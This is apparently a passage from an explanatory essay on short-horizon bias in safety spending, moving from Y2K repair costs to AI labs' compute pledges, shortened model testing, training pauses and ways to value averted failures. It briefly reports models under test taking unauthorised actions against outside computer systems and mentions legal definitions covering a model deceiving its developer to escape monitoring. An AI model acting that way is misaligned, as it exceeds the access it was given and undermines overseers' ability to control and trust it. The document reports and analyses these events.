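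Quiggin makes one comparison that is unaffected by differences between countries. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, when some had barely started repairs, and no critical systems failed. The consultants Gartner had estimated that 35% of all failures would come in 1999, so Quiggin concludes that the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was zero. That is somewhat too confident, because zero failures in 1999 is statistically compatible with an average of up to three, which would imply up to about six in 2000. The start of a financial year also tests accounting software better than it tests the controls of a power station. Still, this evidence was available months before the deadline and made a general collapse unlikely.

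### The last dollar

Suppose a company has three groups of systems and decides to check and repair them all:

| Systems | Cost of checking and repair | Chance of failure if left alone | Loss from a failure | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments and billing | $10 million | 60% | $100 million | $60 million |
| Internal reports | $10 million | 40% | $15 million | $6 million |
| Equipment with chips | $20 million | 1% | $50 million | $0.5 million |

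The loss from a failure includes the cost of the emergency repair. The company spends $40 million to avoid an expected loss of $66.5 million, so its directors can truthfully say that the programme was worth the money. But most of the money was wasted, because $30 million of it avoided only $6.5 million of expected losses. Each additional dollar spent should avoid at least a dollar of expected loss, so the company should have stopped after payments and billing.

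Britain's tax authority, the Inland Revenue, spent £30 million on repairs, and the government thought a failure could have cost up to £300 million. If a failure would have cost that much, the programme as a whole needed to lower the chance of one by at least 10 percentage points to pay for itself. A reduction that large seems likely, given how many faults other departments found. But the figures don't show whether the Inland Revenue could have stopped at £20 million.

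Some of the apparent waste was spending that organisations would have made anyway. If a company bought a $1 million computer three years early, buying early cost it about $180,000 at a 7% discount rate, and the rest of the price was not a cost of Y2K. Some departments also found systems they didn't need. One British customs region cut its local administrative systems by almost 60% without becoming less effective. These gains justify taking stock of systems, but organisations could have done that without checking every lift.

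*The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, a Commerce Department study from November 1999, expected competition to lead firms to prevent serious losses but accept some risk of smaller failures. Quiggin thinks managers had incentives to be more cautious. Someone who argued for fixing systems only after they failed would get little credit for the money saved but plenty of blame for a failure, while someone who argued for checking everything could credit the checks if nothing went wrong. The threat of lawsuits made caution still more attractive, and Quiggin uses this to explain why English-speaking countries spent so much. That explanation does not fit Sweden, which ranked first in the Cooperation Center's index.

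Suppliers and auditors added to the pressure. By 1997 most audit firms had told their clients to get assurances that critical equipment would keep working. Thomas says some suppliers then refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, so that customers would have to replace it. His admission is more convincing because he had sold Y2K services himself and thinks the danger was serious.

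Phillimore and Davison (2002), in *A precautionary tale*, noted that there was little discussion afterwards of whether the spending had been justified. The usual answer was that it was worth it "just to be on the safe side". They regard Y2K as an example of the precautionary principle, which means acting against a possible danger before scientists are certain about its size. They found it odd that companies and governments that routinely opposed this approach to global warming had championed it for computers. Wanting to be on "the safe side" justifies every dollar equally, so it doesn't help judge whether less spending would have been enough.

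### Telling prevention from a false alarm

In the preparedness paradox, people dismiss a danger because preparation worked, but defenders of a measure can make the opposite mistake and treat the absence of a disaster as proof that the measure worked. The US Department of State's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000) reports an interview in which John Koskinen, who had coordinated the White House's Y2K effort, said that the work had prevented massive disruptions. He may have been right about some systems, but he would have seen about as few disruptions if the danger had been small.

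Suppose a reviewer thinks Y2K was equally likely to be a serious threat or a false alarm. If the threat was serious, the repairs had a 90% chance of preventing major failures, and if it was a false alarm, there were certain to be none. After a new year without major failures in a well-prepared country, the reviewer's probability that the threat was serious falls only from 50% to 47%.

The reviewer then learns that a lightly prepared country was quiet too. If a serious threat would have left that country only a 20% chance of quiet, the probability that the threat was serious falls to 15%. If repairs made elsewhere had raised the country's chance of quiet to 70%, the probability falls only to 39%. Much of the dispute over Italy is about which of these figures is closer to the truth, and more evidence of quiet in well-prepared countries would not help settle it.

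The Senate committee concluded that what people knew in 1998 and early 1999 justified the effort. This is a fair way to judge a decision, but it can't justify continuing to check every chip after tests had shown that the failure rate was thousands of times lower than forecast. Officials also did not try to work out afterwards how much of the spending had been useful. Australia's official account of its programme was 17 pages long and, according to Quiggin, did not try to compare benefits with costs.

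Organisations could have settled much of the argument over the repairs by keeping better records before 2000. The simplest record is a count of faults per system tested, with a note of what each fault would have done, since a wrong date on a printout matters much less than a stopped production line. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 83 used dates in some way. Only 4% of those, or about three controllers, had a Y2K problem. If thousands of firms had published such figures by type of equipment, others could have seen early where checking was worthwhile.

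Engineers could also have copied a random sample of systems onto separate machines, left the copies unrepaired and set their clocks to 1 January 2000. Running a month of ordinary business on each copy would have shown what broke and how long it took to fix, without endangering the real service. If none of 300 copies had a serious failure, engineers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1%. That might reassure a company with 50 systems, but the British government had more than 300,000 critical systems to check, and 1% of those would be 3,000 serious failures. It would have needed larger samples, at least for the most important kinds of system. Tests of single systems would also miss failures that spread from one organisation to another.

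Written predictions would have helped if they had covered unrepaired systems. From September 1999 the Cooperation Center correctly predicted few serious disruptions, but it was predicting what would happen after the repairs, and someone who doubted the need for them would have predicted the same. A useful forecast would have been, for instance, that 30% of unrepaired payroll programs would fail in January and take an average of five days to fix. Supporters and sceptics of the repairs would have given different numbers, and results from the unrepaired copies could have shown whose numbers were closer while there was still time to change the budget.

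## Safety computing power, testing time and training delays at AI labs

AI companies don't know when the dangers they are preparing for might arrive, whereas programmers fixing the Y2K bug had a known deadline. The companies have to decide how much computing power and staff time to devote to controlling systems they have not yet built, and how much delay to accept. The drawbacks are immediate, because a chip running a safety experiment can't serve customers at the same time, and a rival may release its own model during an extra week of testing. OpenAI and Anthropic have made several of these decisions since 2023.

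### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a "superalignment" team and gave it four years to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The company promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over those four years. Four years is far longer than an A/B test or a financial quarter, so the pledge should have protected the research from short reviews.

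The team lasted ten months. OpenAI disbanded it after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen sources, that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's computing budget had never come close to 20%.

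Altman replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. That summer, after senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, he wrote that it would give at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. This differed from the 2023 pledge, which was for research on one long-term problem. The new wording could also cover everyday work such as stopping ChatGPT from answering harmful requests. He gave no figures for what the company had spent so far.

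The original pledge was also vague enough that outsiders can't easily say whether OpenAI broke it. Suppose the company had secured 100 units of computing power by mid-2023, used 25 units in the first year and tripled its use each year after that. It would use 1,000 units over the four years, so the promised 20 units would be 2% of the total. If OpenAI spread them evenly, the research would get 20% of the company's computing power in the first year and 0.7% in the fourth.

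OpenAI could even have kept its promise by giving the team almost nothing for three years and all 20 units in the fourth. In the example, those units would have been 3% of the fourth year's computing power, but 80% of the first year's. So a manager could have had a sensible reason to make the team wait, if the research could be delayed. But if OpenAI had planned to provide the computing power later, it probably wouldn't have disbanded the team in the first year.

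Horizon bias is a plausible explanation for the refusals. A product manager can show within weeks what extra chips would earn, while an alignment researcher may have nothing comparable to show for years. But Leike also said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities. If they thought the research was less promising or less urgent than he did, they might have refused the same requests even if they had looked four years ahead.

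### Days to test a model

The launch date sets the deadline for testing before release. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models for dangerous capabilities. Testers had had six months with GPT-4, and one said some of its dangerous capabilities had been found only after two months. Some testers of o3, which OpenAI released that month, had less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed competition for the shorter testing times.

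OpenAI answered that automated tests had made its checks more efficient, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. That could be true, depending on how much faster the tests had become. Suppose testers have a 10% chance of finding a particular fault each week. Their chance of finding it would rise to 34% over four weeks and 94% over 26 weeks. If automation made them four times as fast, they would have a 34% chance of finding it in one week, still far below the 94% they would have had in 26 weeks without automation.

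The example also shows why a company shouldn't test forever. The first week of testing adds ten percentage points to the chance of finding the fault, and the twenty-sixth adds less than one. But a short evaluation window leads the company to stop too early.

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some evaluators were still complaining of getting days instead of weeks for testing. Many also had to share one connection to the model with other testers and soon hit its usage limits. The number of days is therefore only part of the problem. In the example, a limit that halved the testers' weekly chance of finding the fault would cut the value of four weeks' testing from 34% to 19%.

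Tests are also becoming more expensive. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, received a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that buying information about a single flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000.

Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, thought the short tests and restricted access had a different cause. He told Axios that companies let outsiders test their unreleased models voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. If he is right, a company that looked ten years ahead might still give its testers too little time, because they have no power to demand more.

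More testing time before launch would not catch everything. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argued that a capable and badly aligned model can already do harm during training or internal tests. Evaluators who share this view want to start testing while the company is still training the model. The launch date would then matter less, but the company would have to interrupt training, the most expensive part of the work.

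### Anthropic's dropped commitment

Anthropic had tried to protect itself from this kind of pressure by making a rule in advance. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) found that eight of twelve companies' policies, including Anthropic's, set conditions for halting development. Such a rule helps counter horizon bias because staff write it before they know which product it will delay.

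The third version of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped Anthropic's commitment to stop, even if its competitors did not, when its safeguards fell behind. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and many of the stricter protections are now only recommendations. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances, mainly if it has a significant lead over its rivals and thinks the risk of catastrophe is serious.

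The policy's main justification is competition. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Other reasons Anthropic gave were that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to regulate, and that some of the security measures planned for more advanced models might be impossible for one company without government help.

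A company with horizon bias would also drop a promise just as keeping it began to hurt the company. But Anthropic's main argument, that stopping alone would hand the lead to less careful companies, would hold over a long review period as well as a short one. If the argument is right, the result would still be bad in ten years. The argument is weaker against short delays, which may reduce a company's lead but leave it able to compete.

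### Roadmaps and risk reports

The new policy replaced part of the old rule with public reporting. Anthropic now publishes a safety roadmap with goals for security, alignment and other protections, and openly grades its own progress. The policy describes the roadmap as a way to force through work that needs several parts of the company to cooperate, or even make sacrifices, and that may conflict with immediate commercial priorities. Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and how well its safeguards address them.

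Both work against horizon bias by setting early deadlines for work whose benefits are distant. Better protection against theft may prevent a disaster in 2029 or never visibly prevent anything, but if the company has announced that it will finish the work by July, everyone can see in July whether it has. But Anthropic chooses the goals, grades its own work and can change the plan. The roadmap's goals are also not binding, so the main penalty for missing one is embarrassment.

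Outsiders have already criticised the reports. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

Anthropic's second report, published in August, covered February to July. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a gap in one of its automatic filters that it had missed for eleven months, and revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological risks as a result. In a review that counted only visible harm, the company might have had no reason to mention that gap.

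Independent review is less regular than the reports themselves. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can ask for an external review, but Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not asked for one of the August report. METR did review two sections. Its review of the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied entirely on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing.

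### How fast the research was going

METR had much more access when it reviewed the section on automated research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

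From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. Anthropic's public wording, "less than two", was consistent with that estimate but understated the pace, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

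METR separately estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR compared the present with an earlier period, while Anthropic compared its research with how fast it would go without AI. The two estimates are related because METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but they need not be equal.

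Readers can't check much of this for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

Understating the pace of AI progress can make a review period too short even if its length stays the same. If a dangerous capability is twelve months away at the old pace, it is six months away at twice that pace. A company that plans nine months ahead and still assumes the old pace would leave out a danger it should have included. Six months would also bring as much progress as a year used to, so a company that reports every six months would have to report every three to cover the same amount of progress in each report.

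### Pauses after visible incidents

In the summer of 2026, both companies disclosed that models under test had taken unauthorised actions against outside computer systems. Both then paused some training. Anthropic announced another delay in November that did not follow an incident.

| Announced | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its newest models | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
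| About 1 September | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models, then the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Until it had better safeguards |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI also had evidence that Astra, one of its forthcoming models, might have reached the level of hacking ability that the company's safety policy calls "Critical", as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. At that level, the policy requires safeguards during development as well as before release. The August pause therefore resulted partly from an older rule, of the kind that Anthropic had weakened in February.

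OpenAI estimated that monitoring under the new safeguards would add about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitored, according to Liu (2026), in *急踩刹车* ("Slamming on the brakes"), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. The 2023 pledge was also for 20%, but of a different quantity. The added computing power is for monitoring today's models, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI has funded the long-term research.

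These pauses show that the companies will delay training once something has gone wrong. They are weak evidence about horizon bias, because after an incident even a short evaluation window includes some of the harm, and managers at OpenAI and Anthropic had already seen a failure that summer. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a commentator who posts as Roon welcomed the pauses but added, "Next time let's do it proactively". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, wanted predictable and verifiable limits on the whole industry instead of one-off decisions.

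### A delay that no incident prompted

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text and other data. Amodei's main reasons were to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He said that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the decision. The company would wait longer if it was not satisfied in January, he said, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

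Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had yet reached. The requirement was much like the rule Anthropic dropped in February, except that it was now voluntary and applied to one model.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April, as Nolan reports. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* that the company planned to move more than 100 others to safety. Anthropic is also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own code to make its models harder to steal. Engineers who do this work add nothing to next month's product, but the size of that loss is hard to judge without knowing how many engineers stayed on product work.

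This is a better test than the summer pauses because there was no new incident, but it is still imperfect. The earlier incidents were only a few months old, and more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had since signed an open letter asking the government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. A company might also accept a delay partly for benefits that arrive within the year. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that responsible practices have helped Anthropic recruit, and that competitors often become interested in a practice once job candidates mention it.

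Outsiders can't be sure how much Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought an insider would expose a fake pause. Liu reports that in August some people similarly wondered whether "safety" was OpenAI's convenient explanation for a training run that was going badly. Independent evaluators with access to a company's schedules could settle these questions, and Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators.

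### Two to three days

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used its model to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so most of the time isn't lost. When pretraining starts in January, they can use whatever they have learned since November.

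A shorter but repeated delay could matter more. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. Lifland predicts that if the company continued this throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei proposes writing a delay of 60 to 90 days into law. Lifland estimates that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

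The two to three days measure postponement, but Anthropic's stated aim was better security and alignment. If the company used the six weeks to fix a weakness that would have let thieves copy the model, the model would be safer for as long as anyone wanted to steal it, even if it arrived no later. But if Anthropic didn't improve its safeguards in that time, the world would gain little more than a delay of two to three days.

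The estimate is still useful, because it shows that the delay buys very little time for anyone else. Governments writing regulations, or companies repairing software before more capable models can attack it, would gain two or three days. Nearly all the benefit depends on what Anthropic does with its six weeks, and the company could make that visible by publishing which tests its safeguards failed in November and passed in January. (Putting a money value on such a delay requires further assumptions, which belong with the methods for valuing averted failures.)

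### Racing

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay could use up to half of it. In September, he had already warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom.

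Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, illustrated the case for staying in the race with hypothetical numbers. If the arrival of very powerful AI has an 80% chance of going well with Anthropic in the lead and a 60% chance with someone else in the lead, Anthropic stopping alone would be a bad bet. With the same numbers, a short delay that raised Anthropic's chance of success from 80% to 81% would be worthwhile as long as it added less than about five percentage points to the chance that a rival took the lead.

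These probabilities are guesses, and a company will tend to believe it is the safest leader. But even a far-sighted company could refuse a delay for this reason.

The risk of losing the lead also depends on what rivals do. According to Deutscher, OpenAI announced a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared that it had similarly delayed its own next flagship model. If both companies wait, neither loses much ground to the other. But in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI credits competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

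### Investors and quarterly reports

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, raising $81 billion in the largest share offering on record. OpenAI was reportedly preparing its own listing in September, with both companies hoping for valuations of about a trillion dollars. Investors now have more ways to pressure Anthropic, though the studies of earnings pressure discussed alongside the refineries reach different conclusions about how much harm this does.

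Since 1970, the United States has generally required listed companies to report their results every quarter. In September 2025, President Trump called for half-yearly reports instead, and the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which makes the rule, supported a change. The difference is small for AI safety, because a safeguard that prevents a disaster in three years looks equally useless after three months and after six.

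Anthropic's shares gave no sign that investors objected to the delay. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, they had fallen below their $83 offering price the week before, but rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the announcement. One day's trading can't show why people bought the shares, and Amodei's essay covered much besides the delay.

OpenAI slowed down in August even though its investors were less content. Its revenue had grown by 18% from the first quarter to the second, but its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and some shareholders were disappointed that it was falling behind Anthropic, as Liu reports. Investor pressure did not prevent the pause, but Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones.

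Horizon bias should discourage long tests before release more than delays at the start of training, because a company that holds back a finished model can lose sales at once. If Anthropic starts to pretrain a model in January instead of November, the model would not have reached customers by the end of 2026 in either case, so a review of the last quarter of 2026 would miss the lost sales as well as the safety benefits.

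The record partly fits this prediction, because both companies have delayed training while outside testers complain that they get only days before a launch. One exception came in September, when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain (quoted in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). That decision came soon after further incidents. By contrast, in the sycophancy episode of 2025, OpenAI launched a model despite its testers' doubts.

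### Honest disagreement about the danger

People who look equally far ahead can still disagree about how much caution is enough. Amodei thinks that with the right choices the risks of AI can become "very small", and that pausing development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and probably an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate that agreement. He therefore sees the six weeks that Amodei considers a serious sacrifice as a small step towards what is needed. A longer evaluation window would not settle their disagreement, because both already take the possible catastrophe into account.

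Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even though this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't. Both can point to examples, and too little information is public to show which kind of decision is more common.

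Of the decisions described here, the shortened tests are the most likely cases of horizon bias, though competition explains them at least as well. Competition explains Anthropic's change of policy better than horizon bias does. Either could explain why requests for chips were refused at OpenAI, as could a disagreement about research.

Little is public about how AI labs review their staff and budgets. Companies announce pledges, pauses and transfers of engineers, but outsiders rarely learn whether managers judge a safety team by its results over a quarter or over several years, or what a team must show to keep its computing power. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a longer review period would have changed a decision. For OpenAI's superalignment team, the most useful evidence would be the requests for chips that the company's leaders turned down, the reasons they gave at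 the time, and how the company used the chips instead.

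## Estimating the value of failures an AI lab has averted

A lab can usually estimate what delaying a model will cost, but judging whether the delay is worthwhile also requires valuing the failures it might avert. Suppose a lab could launch a model today, but its safety team asks for six weeks to repair the safeguards that stop hackers from misusing it. The finance department expects the delay to cost $500 million in lost profit. The safety team fears a cyberattack, carried out with the model's help, that does $50 billion of damage. If the lab agrees to the delay, a review at the end of the quarter would record a loss of $500 million and no benefit. These figures are invented and aren't estimates for Anthropic's six-week delay.

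### The break-even point

The simplest method is to work out how large the benefit would have to be. If *C* is the cost of the delay and *L* the loss it might avert, the delay pays for itself when it lowers the probability of that loss by at least

$$\Delta p^{*} = \frac{C}{L} = \frac{\$0.5\text{ billion}}{\$50\text{ billion}} = 1\%$$

The lab then has to judge whether a reduction of one percentage point is plausible, which is easier than estimating the reduction exactly.

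The threshold depends on when the loss would come and who would bear it. If the attack came in four years and the lab discounted at 7% a year, the delay would have to lower the risk by 1.3 percentage points to break even. If the lab expected to pay only $10 billion of the damage itself, the delay would have to lower the risk by five points for the lab to break even, though one point would still be enough for society as a whole.

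An expert survey gives a rough basis for estimating the value of averted failures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 AI experts, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. On average, they put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5% if companies and governments took no further precautions, and at 12% with "pragmatic" precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

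For a $100 billion loss, the imaginary lab would need to reduce the risk by half a percentage point. That is about a twentieth of the reduction the experts expected from all companies and governments over five years, which is a lot for one lab to achieve in six weeks. The comparison is loose, because the survey described the precautions only briefly and experts may have imagined quite different policies. The percentages are also expert opinions that nobody has checked against events.

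### Building the reduction from steps

A risk model breaks the route to a disaster into steps and estimates the probability of each. For the imaginary lab it might look like this:

| Step (all figures invented) | Launch now | Launch after the delay |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards have a hole that attackers can find | 40% | 20% |
| A capable group tries to use it for a major attack | 50% | 50% |
| The attack succeeds and does $50 billion of damage | 10% | 10% |
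| Chance of the loss | 2% | 1% |

The delay lowers the risk by one point, so it is worth exactly what it costs. But that value is the product of four guesses: the improvement in the safeguards, the chance of an attempt, the chance of success and the damage. Halving any one of them halves the value to $250 million, and doubling one raises it to $1 billion. If all four are twice as high as they should be, the delay is worth only $31 million, and if all four are half what they should be, it is worth $8 billion.

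The table also leaves out what attackers would do instead. If half of those shut out could mount the same attack with a rival's model, the delay would avert only half as much damage.

Researchers have begun to publish models of this kind. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimated how much extra damage cybercrime would cause if the public had access to an AI model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. For each type of attack, they multiplied the yearly number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtracted the damage that would happen without AI. Their total was $67.9 billion a year.

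They assumed that AI would not help defenders at all. About 73% of the $67.9 billion total came from common attacks such as phishing, where defenders probably do benefit. If AI helped defenders prevent three-quarters of that damage, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. Every figure also scales with the estimated worldwide cost of cybercrime. That estimate is $500 billion a year, but the true cost could plausibly be anything from $100 billion to $1 trillion. At those extremes, the original total would be about $14 billion or $136 billion.

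Six weeks of $30.7 billion a year is about $3.5 billion, so even the lower estimate would seem to justify a $500 million delay from society's point of view. However, this assumes that the delay prevents six weeks of attacks rather than postponing them, and that attackers have no equally good model in the meantime. Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as illustrative guesses and say the calculation should not settle decisions about releases.

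Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of different cyberattacks. For the model of ransomware attacks on small businesses, they compared estimates from nine human experts with estimates from experts simulated by an AI model. The two groups gave similar probabilities for the steps of an attack, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The groups' estimates of how much AI raised the total risk could differ more than tenfold. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. Their comparison suggests that a lab should first check its guesses about the number of attackers and the size of the damage, because those quantities, unlike probabilities, have no fixed upper limit.

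### Near misses and incident reports

A lab could also score the near misses in its own records, the way the nuclear regulator does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that its logs for the past year contain 14 near misses. One had a 1-in-200 chance of leading to the $50 billion loss, three had a 1-in-1,000 chance and ten had a 1-in-10,000 chance. These chances add up to 0.9%, or an expected loss of $450 million. If the repairs would have removed half of that risk, they are worth $225 million a year. The lab would reject the delay if it counted one year of benefits and approve it if it counted three, provided the repairs keep working that long.

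More than half of the total comes from a single event. If nobody had noticed that event, the repairs would appear to be worth only $100 million a year.

Outsiders can't do this calculation with public data. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) reports that the Stanford AI Index counted 149 harmful AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The counts don't weight incidents by severity or adjust for how much people used AI. If use had tripled from 2023 to 2025, incidents would have fallen relative to use.

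News coverage also affects the counts. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats counts from the two best-known databases, which rely heavily on press reports, as a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. Harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that journalists can report, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children. Information about costs is missing too. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclosed in filings to American regulators. When a filing left out the kind of risk involved, the researchers could not tell whether the incident had cost the company nothing or the company had not disclosed the cost.

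New laws will produce better records of harm but few records of near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the legal definitions. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, but mainly covers harm that has already happened. California's law, whose definition New York has adopted, also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. There is no widely used system for recording AI near misses and no standard scale of severity.

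Even a good voluntary reporting system would have limits. NASA has long collected confidential reports of near misses from people in aviation. The reports are useful for finding faults to fix, but *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes NASA's warning that they can't show how often near misses happen or whether they are becoming more common. To calculate a rate, a lab would need to search a random sample of its model's conversations and actions for near misses and record how many it had checked.

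### What a premium reveals

Insurance could provide an estimate that someone has staked money on. If an insurer covered the whole $50 billion loss and agreed with the probabilities in the risk model, it would charge at least $1 billion to cover a launch today and at least $500 million to cover one after the delay. The saving on the premium would equal the cost of the delay.

But real policies have limits. If the insurer would pay at most $1 billion, the repairs would cut the premium for this risk from $20 million to $10 million. The lab would save only $10 million by waiting, although the repairs averted an expected loss of $500 million, because other people would bear the damage above the limit. Most of the total premium might also reflect smaller, more frequent accidents, which are a poor guide to the risk of a catastrophe.

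Trout notes that insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. Insurers have sometimes charged too little to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to complete box-ticking exercises or hide information. Insurers can also have the same short horizon that premiums are supposed to correct. Commercial policies usually run for a year, so an insurer has little reason to reward a repair that prevents an accident in year four, when the lab may have switched insurers. Insurance can also make a lab less careful, because the insurer will pay for part of the damage.

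Trout proposes that the law require a few leading AI developers to insure their catastrophic risks with one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. The insurer would have no rivals to undercut, and it would still cover the same labs when a repair brought benefits years later. But it would have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, and for that it would need something like the risk model above.

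### Society's willingness to pay

None of these estimates includes the possibility that advanced AI kills everyone. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses an economic model to value that risk as governments value other threats to life. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's national income per head.

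In his main example, the risk of extinction is 1%, it arises once, in ten years' time, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an amount equal to a full year of GDP would remove half of that removable part. Jones discounts at about 1% a year and gives no weight to future generations. If *X* is total spending, measured in years of GDP, the remaining risk is

$$\delta(X) = 0.01\left[1 - 0.5\left(1 - 0.5^{X}\right)\right]$$

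Jones concludes that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years to reduce the risk from AI. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the rest, because the risk was too small or money did too little to reduce it.

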